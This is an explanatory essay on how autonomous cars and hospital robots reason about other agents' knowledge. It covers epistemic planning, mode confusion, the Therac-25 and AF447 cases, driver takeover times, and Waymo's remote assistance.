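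In both versions, a car reasons about where its neighbours are, not what they know. In the realistic version it lacks a distance, which one answer supplies. It could also manage without the answer by assuming the weakest braking that the law allows. If that were 4 m/s², the car behind would need 112.5 metres to stop, so the first car would have to leave that much room instead of 75 metres. On this stretch of motorway, the answer saves 37.5 metres of road but isn't necessary for safety.

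Schwammberger (2017), in *Imperfect Knowledge in Autonomous Urban Traffic Manoeuvres*, extends the lane-change method to crossings, which are harder. A car that sees only the size of other cars cannot tell whether an approaching car's braking distance already reaches into the crossing, so it has to exchange messages with every car on the crossing or approaching it. Schwammberger leaves the safety proof to future work and assumes that no car has a human driver.

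### People who follow no protocol

A human driver does not answer requests from other cars' software, and may not have noticed those cars. Car A can still treat the driver as an object with a position and limits, but it may then wait a long time at a busy crossing. It can also try to find out whether the driver has noticed it. Suppose that 80% of approaching drivers have noticed A. If A rolls forward half a metre, 90% of the drivers who have noticed it slow down, but so do 10% of those who haven't, for other reasons. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a driver who slows down has noticed A is about 97%. If the driver doesn't slow down, the chance falls to about 31%.

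Rolling forward gives A information it could not get by watching from a standstill. But once the driver has slowed enough to stop short of the crossing, A can judge whether to go from the car's position and speed alone. Estimating what the driver has noticed mainly helps A act a second or two sooner. Rolling forward also carries a risk, because a driver startled by the movement may brake hard in front of another car.

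The case for tracking beliefs is stronger when a person's false belief causes the danger. In epistemic planning, a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and both the goal and the actions can involve what agents know or believe. *Design of a Solver for Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning* (Fabiano, 2019) gives an overview of the field.

Suppose the pharmacy's computer used such a planner in the medicine delivery. Its records show that the doctor has changed the order, that the nurse has opened the new one, and that nobody has told the robot. It cannot detect that the nurse assumes the robot knows, but it can treat this as a possibility. It can prevent the handover by telling the robot about the change or by telling the nurse that the robot has not been told. If the robot has no radio contact in the corridor, only the message to the nurse will work. A planner that tracked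 only facts about the order would never send that message, because the nurse already has those facts.

A locked tray would also prevent the wrong dose, without anyone modelling the nurse's beliefs. But when the tray wouldn't open, the nurse might assume it was broken.

Such planning can take an enormous amount of computation. According to Fabiano, if actions can both change facts about the world and depend on what agents know or believe, as "go if you know the crossing is clear" does, no algorithm can always determine whether a plan exists. Most planners therefore restrict the problem, for example by limiting how deeply beliefs can be nested. The nurse's mistake needs only two levels, because she believes that the robot knows. Without such restrictions, Fabiano says, planners can currently handle only very short plans. He also finds existing treatments of agents with false beliefs unsatisfactory.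 His own solver was at an early stage, and he did not test it on a robot.

More simply, a robot could keep a separate copy of the facts for each person it works with and update that copy only when the person could have observed the change. If a nurse last looked at her screen at 10:00 and the order changed at 10:05, the robot's copy for her would still contain the old order. The robot could then explain the change when it brought the new dose, before she refused the tray. But the copy would be wrong if a colleague had phoned her about the new order.

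Some robots use a language model to choose their next step, and their builders may hope that the model can keep track of other people's beliefs without such a list. Psychologists test this ability in young children by telling them a story in which someone moves an object while its owner is away, then asking where the owner will look for it. An engineer could similarly tell a language model about the changed order and ask which dose the nurse expects. A correct answer would be weak evidence, because the model may have seen many similar stories in training. A better test would change one detail, such as whether the nurse was looking at her screen when the order changed, and check that the answer changed with it. The engineer would also have to check that the robot acted on the answer, unlike the robot arms that registered a new instruction and still reached for the old object.

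### False messages

So far, this section has assumed that messages may be lost but are never false. If B might signal that it will give way and then keep coming, A cannot know from the message that it is safe, however rarely B does this. Further acknowledgements do not help, because they only confirm that the first message arrived.

A message can still change a system's degree of belief. Suppose that 70% of the cars on the side road give way and announce it, and that one in 1,000 of the others falsely sends the same message. After a message, the chance that the car will keep coming is about 1 in 2,300. But this figure is of little use against a deliberate attacker, who can lie whenever it will do the most harm.

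The effect of a false message on the intersection protocol depends on what the message is about. If someone broadcasts the move of a car that doesn't exist, other cars may wait for it, but they still get through because the order of lanes keeps rotating. A real car that lies about its own move is more dangerous. Suppose a car from the south announces a right turn but drives straight on. A car from the west that wants to turn left goes, because its path does not conflict with a right turn, and both cars head for the same exit. The proof excludes this case because its model defines "go" as making the intended move. Alpturer and colleagues leave for future work the case of cars that break the rules to get through sooner.

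On the motorway, a false "no" only delays a lane change, but a false "yes" puts a car into a space that another car may need for braking.

In Rakow's method, the rules that a car's beliefs must follow can include "If A promises to give way, I can rely on it." If the promise is false, the car's beliefs can follow every rule and still lead to a crash. Fabiano models trust as a relation between agents, so how an agent treats an announcement depends on whether it trusts the speaker. But he assumes that every agent can see who trusts whom, and cars from different manufacturers usually could not see this.

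A digital signature can show which car sent a message, but not whether the message is true. A can also compare B's promise with its position, speed and maximum braking. If B is 20 metres from the crossing at 14 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s² at most, it needs 24.5 metres to stop, so A should ignore its promise to give way. This check also catches honest mistakes, such as a promise from a car whose brakes are worse than its software assumes. But it doesn't work at the hidden crossing, because A can't see B. There, A would have to trust the sender or drive slowly enough to stop.

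### Testing the two views against each other

An experiment could compare three versions of the same car at the same junctions in the same simulated traffic. The first would use only positions and limits. The second would also use messages, following a rule like that of Alpturer and colleagues. The third would also estimate what other drivers and cars know. The experimenters would vary how many messages get lost, how many cars have no radio and how many messages are false, then compare the waiting times of versions with equally few collisions. If estimating what others know did not shorten the wait, or did so only when every message was true, the engineers' view would be right for junctions.

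Simulated drivers behave as their programmers expect, so this experiment could not settle the dispute about people. Incident reports from hospitals would be better evidence. Investigators would look for incidents like the nurse's, in which everyone had the right facts about the patient and the medicine but somebody was wrong about what a colleague or a machine knew. They would then ask whether a simple safeguard, such as the locked tray, would have prevented the harm. The argument for robots that keep track of what people know would be stronger the more often such safeguards would have failed.

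## Whether people can tell what the machine knows

Engineers often rely on a person to catch what a machine misses. Uber counted on the operator in its test car to brake, and the robots that ask for help reach their promised success rate only if the person who answers is right. The third point of dispute is whether a person beside, behind or far away from a machine can notice what it does not know. Those who rely on people argue that a driver or nurse sees the road or patient directly and can catch errors the machine cannot detect. Critics reply that people can correct a machine only if they accurately understand what it is doing, which its design may prevent. They want engineers to verify that understanding as well as the machine.

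### Mode confusion

A mode is a setting that changes how a machine behaves, such as automated or manual driving. Mode confusion occurs when the operator is wrong about which mode the machine is in. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) shows how to look for mode confusion during design. The engineer describes the machine as a set of states and the events that change them, and describes the operator's understanding of the machine, called a mental model, in the same way. A program then runs both descriptions through every possible sequence of events and reports any sequence after which they disagree.

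Rushby's example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators. One captain set the autopilot to climb to 5,000 feet and level off. Near that height, the autopilot switched by itself into a levelling mode, which took over the job of stopping at 5,000 feet and cancelled the original instruction. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the climb rate. This took the autopilot out of the levelling mode, and nothing remained to stop the climb. The captain noticed as the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, and it levelled off at about 5,500. The only sign that adjusting the climb rate could now have this effect was that the letters "ALT" had disappeared from a small display.

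In Rushby's version of the pilot's mental model, an instruction to level off stays in force until the aircraft reaches the chosen height or the pilot cancels it. His tool, Murφ, found the captain's sequence in 0.24 seconds. Rushby then added a repair that two other researchers had proposed. The tool found a new disagreement, because holding the current height now cancelled the instruction. Fixing that exposed a third disagreement. The final design had seven reachable states and no disagreements. Rushby did not know how closely his description matched the real autopilot, so the example demonstrates the method but does not certify the aircraft.

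### A car that silently stops steering

Suppose a driver switches her car between manual and automated mode with one button. The car also silently returns to manual mode when the lane markings end. The driver believes that only the button changes the mode.

| Event | Car's mode | Mode in the driver's mental model |
|---|---|---|
| start | manual | manual |
| driver presses the button | automated | automated |
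| lane markings end | manual | automated |
| driver presses the button to take over | automated | manual |

After the markings end, neither the driver nor the car is steering. If the driver notices the car drifting and presses the button to take control, she instead switches the automation back on, and both she and the car try to steer. A model checker would find the first mismatch after two events.

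Rushby also modeled forgetting by adding an event that could reverse the pilot's memory of a setting at any moment. As a remedy, he added a light that shows the real setting. If the pilot looked at the light before every action, her mental model was right whenever she acted.

A light would prevent the driver's mistake with the button, but not the period in which nobody steers, because she is doing nothing then and has no reason to look at it. In a car, the two descriptions also have to agree between the driver's actions. One solution is for the car to sound an alarm and keep steering until she takes the wheel. This design passes the check if she always hears the alarm and the car can steer without lane markings until she takes over.

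Rushby suggests checking a pilot's mental model of one aircraft against another aircraft to show what pilots must relearn when they change type. The same check would suit drivers who hire an unfamiliar car. But the method searches for faults using plausible mental models, so finding none does not prove that drivers will never be surprised. It also does not account for how hard it can be to recall the right mental model or attend to too many things at once.

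### What a display lets an operator know

A driver who isn't watching the road has the same local state before and after the markings end, so she doesn't know, in the sense of K, that the car is steering, even while it is. She only believes it, and practice with this car would strengthen her belief without turning it into knowledge.

*A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (Moses and Shamo, 2013) applies the framework of Halpern and Moses to human operators. Moses and Shamo find the framework's formal notion of knowledge, K, unsuitable for people because it assumes that they know every logical consequence of what they know and rules out false conclusions, although misleading displays often cause trouble. They therefore define bounded knowledge, which an operator acquires in three steps.

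1. She reads the displays. A nurse sees that the robot's order dates from 10:00 and that the order on her own screen dates from 10:05.
2. She draws conclusions that take no effort, such as that the two times differ.
3. She applies the rules she has learned, once. From "if the times differ, the robot has an old order", she concludes that the robot has an old order.

She cannot use the result of the third step to start another round of reasoning, because operators usually have little time. Moses and Shamo then require her knowledge to be sound, meaning that everything she concludes is true, and adequate, meaning that she always knows when the system is in an unacceptable state.

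They prove that in a sound system, an operator has bounded knowledge only of things she also knows in the sense of K. So if the displays look the same in a bad state and a good one, no training can make her knowledge both sound and adequate, and the designer has to change the displays.

Moses and Shamo study the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that gave six people massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. In two of the accidents, the operator entered the treatment data and then corrected it so quickly that the machine did not register the correction. Her screen showed the new values and the machine appeared ready, but it treated the patient with the old ones. Moses and Shamo compare this with a run in which the machine does register the correction. The operator sees the same thing in both, so she does not know whether the machine is ready. They prove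 that showing her whether the machine has processed the correction would solve the problem.

The nurse in the medicine delivery made the same kind of mistake when she assumed that a change on her screen had reached the robot. If the robot's display shows only "order loaded", she cannot tell whether it has. If the display showed the time of the order, she could tell, but only if she looked at it and had learned to compare the times. Moses and Shamo assume that the operator reads every display correctly and reaches her conclusions instantly.

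### Inferring what a pilot has missed

An operator's actions can also reveal what she does not know. Ahrenbach (2018), in *Reasoning About Safety-Critical Information Flow Between Pilot and Computer*, developed a logic for inferring this and applied it to Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice had probably blocked one of the probes that measure airspeed. The airspeed indicators disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft entered a mode without some of its usual protections against stalling. The pilot then pulled the nose up hard, which would have been safe only in the normal mode with consistent airspeed readings. The logic derives the pilot's state of mind in four steps.

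1. He pulled the nose up, so he believed that the conditions for doing so safely held.
2. Anyone who believes something also believes that he knows it.
3. The conditions did not hold, and nobody can know something false, so he did not know that they held.
4. If he had known that he did not know, he would also have believed that he did not know, which contradicts step 2. So he did not know that he did not know.

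The driver whose car has silently stopped steering is in the same position when she looks down at her phone.

Ahrenbach distinguishes two properties that a cockpit could guarantee. The stronger is that whenever an action is unsafe, the pilot knows it is unsafe. The weaker is that whenever an action is unsafe, he at least knows that he does not know it to be safe. At the hidden crossing, car A can guarantee only the weaker property. It cannot show a person in the driver's seat whether there is a car behind the van, but it can shade the hidden part of the side road on its screen, so that she knows nobody has established that the road is clear.

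Ahrenbach also proposed a monitor that would detect an unsafe input, infer which reading the pilot had missed, and dim the less important displays until the pilot corrected the input. The first step of his proof is weak because it holds only for pilots who never act by accident, in panic, or knowing that they are taking a risk. He calls a mistaken belief about the mode the only explanation for the nose-up commands, but he assumes that every unsafe input comes from some such belief, so his logic cannot rule out other explanations. A monitor would still be useful, because it could raise an alarm from the unsafe input alone.

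### How quickly people take over

Wang and Pinto observe that safety analyses have traditionally treated the operator only as a way to reduce hazards, although people also fail. They say researchers find workload, trust and boredom hard to define or measure directly, and they cite evidence that people perform worse with too little to do as well as with too much. Supervising a car that almost always drives correctly gives a person too little to do.

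Researchers have measured one part of the problem in detail, the time a driver takes to resume control when the car requests it. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review from 2025, found that mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an average of 2.72 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 76 metres in the average time and about 550 metres in the longest. The review attributes the variation to differences in drivers, traffic and what the drivers were doing at the time. Much of the evidence comes from simulators, and the review notes that times in real cars can differ substantially.

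Two simulator studies from Delft University of Technology show how researchers collect such figures. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), each participant took over nine times, in scenarios with different traffic and different tasks occupying the driver. The car requested each takeover at a random moment 30 to 60 seconds into the automated drive. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), participants worked on a memory task while the car drove at 100 km/h. After each takeover, they rated how much more or less time they would have liked, on a scale from −10 to +10 seconds. This rating is useful because a driver can take over quickly and still feel rushed.

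These designs probably overestimate how well drivers respond to takeover requests. Participants had practised and knew that a request would come within a minute, whereas a driver on a motorway may wait months for one. Samples can also cover a narrow age range. The 41 participants in the driving-simulator study *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) were aged 20 to 35, with an average age of 23.

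*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites earlier findings that takeover time alone does not show whether a takeover is safe, since that also depends on how well the driver understands the situation. It adds that most studies of drivers' responses report averages, which can hide the dangerous cases. For example, if nine in ten drivers take 2 seconds to take over and the tenth takes 9, the average is 2.7 seconds. Judging by that average, a car that gives five seconds' warning leaves enough time, but one driver in ten would take over too late.

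The largest gap is that all these measurements begin when the car requests help, so they cover only cases where the car has detected its own limits. In Tempe, the software detected an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, less than half the average takeover time, so a request at that point would have come too late for most drivers. If a car never detects its mistake, it makes no request, and the driver has to notice the mistake by watching both the road and the car.

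### Displays that show what the car has detected

A screen that shows what the car has detected could make such mistakes visible. If a cyclist is ahead but not on the screen, the driver has a reason to brake.

*Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (Tanevska, Ratheesh Kumar and colleagues, 2025) compared two such displays in an online study with 206 licensed drivers aged 20 to 73. One resembled a simple satellite navigation screen, while the other showed everything the car was processing and what it would do next. Each participant saw only one display. They went through two scenarios in random order, each told through pictures and a short narrative. In one, another car cut in dangerously on a motorway. In the other, the participant's car slowed to 20 km/h on an empty suburban street for no visible reason, and then a school came into view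 from behind some trees. At each of six moments, participants chose what they would do, from checking their phone to taking over the controls.

Tanevska and colleagues used the answers to build Markov chains, which give the probability of moving from one choice to another. They report that these probabilities could differ significantly depending on the display, the scenario and the participants' demographics. This shows that the amount of information can change how much control people give a car, but not that they gave it control at the right times. The participants were looking at pictures, with no risk of a crash.

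Wang and Pinto describe signal detection theory, which researchers could use to separate a person's ability to tell two situations apart from her general readiness to respond.

| Display | Drivers intervene when the car is wrong | Drivers intervene when the car is right |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 8 of 10 | 18 of 90 |
| Detailed | 5 of 10 | 3 of 90 |

In this invented example, drivers with the detailed display intervene far less often and would probably report more trust in the car. They also miss five mistakes instead of two. A study that measured only trust or the number of interventions would favour the detailed display.

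People outside the car have a harder time telling what it knows. If a car stops at a crossing and lights up a sign to show that it is giving way, a pedestrian still cannot tell whether it has detected her or stopped for someone else. To know that, she would need a signal that changes with her position.

### Remote assistance for robotaxis

A robotaxi has no driver, so it relies on remote staff, whom Alphabet's Waymo calls fleet response agents. According to a May 2024 company post quoted in Tangermann's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*, a car's software can request more information about the scene from an agent when it encounters something unusual. The agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and can choose a lane or propose a path. The software treats the answer as one input among several and stays in control of the car.

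Senators questioned Waymo about this in February 2026. Mauricio Peña, its chief safety officer, testified that some agents work in the Philippines. SFist's *Some Waymos Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026) quotes him as saying, "They provide guidance, they do not remotely drive the vehicles." Senator Ed Markey objected that the agents' information could be out of date. In response to the criticism, Waymo said that agents must hold a driving licence and pass checks of their driving and criminal records. SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars* reports that a separate team in the United States works with emergency services after a collision.

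If Waymo's account is accurate, the agents do not have to spot a hazard in time to prevent a crash, so takeover time matters much less than it does for a driver. Agents can notice things that the software has misclassified, but they can help only if the car sends a request and waits for the answer. The Cruise taxi moved off 0.05 seconds after it had stopped, before anyone could have looked at its cameras. A verifier judging the arrangement would need to know how often cars fail to request help when they should, and how often agents misread a scene. Licences and background checks provide little evidence about either.

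According to SFist, more than 20 Waymo cars in Austin and six in Atlanta have reportedly driven past stopped school buses with their stop signs out, and the NTSB has opened an investigation. For remote assistance, the important findings would be whether those cars asked for help and, if so, what the remote agents answered.

Remote help can also fail for many cars at once. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, numerous robotaxis stood still in the middle of busy streets. SlashGear takes this as a sign of how much the cars depend on an internet connection. Too many requests at once could have the same effect. If 500 cars each send one request every five hours and an agent needs 30 seconds to answer, one agent could handle them all, though some cars would have to wait when requests overlap. If the traffic lights go out and each car sends a request every five minutes, the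 company needs 50 agents working without a break. A staffing plan based on the assumption that requests are independent would underestimate this need, and the calculations for repeated sensor readings had a similar flaw.

DiFeliciantonio (2026) reports in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* that the power-cut failures and the traffic jams on 4 July had brought public scrutiny by July 2026. Pho (2026) describes proposed federal standards meant to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency services in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*. Such standards would make it harder for a car to stop and wait for an answer, so companies would need either more agents or cars that can move out of the way safely without help.

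### What hospital staff believe about a robot

The Therac-25 accidents show that hospital staff can be wrong about what a machine has registered even when every value on their screen is correct. Researchers could measure how common such mistaken beliefs are with the medicine robot before anyone is harmed. The handover robot BERT2 estimated whether a person was ready, but in this study researchers would have to ask people what they believe about the robot.

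Researchers could interrupt deliveries at random moments and ask the nurse which order the robot is following, when it last received a message from the pharmacy, and what it would do if the order changed now. They would check the answers against the robot's log. In some trials, using dummy medicine, they would change the order without updating the robot. Half the nurses would see the time of the robot's order on its display, and half would see only "order loaded". For a surgical robot, researchers could test whether everyone in the operating theatre can tell which instruments the surgeon's controls are moving.

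If 60 nurses in a row answered correctly, the researchers could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 20 nurses would hold a false belief in that situation. A hospital with 200 changed orders a month might still see up to ten such mistakes, so it would have reason to keep the locked tray. The researchers would also have to repeat the test once the nurses were used to the robot.
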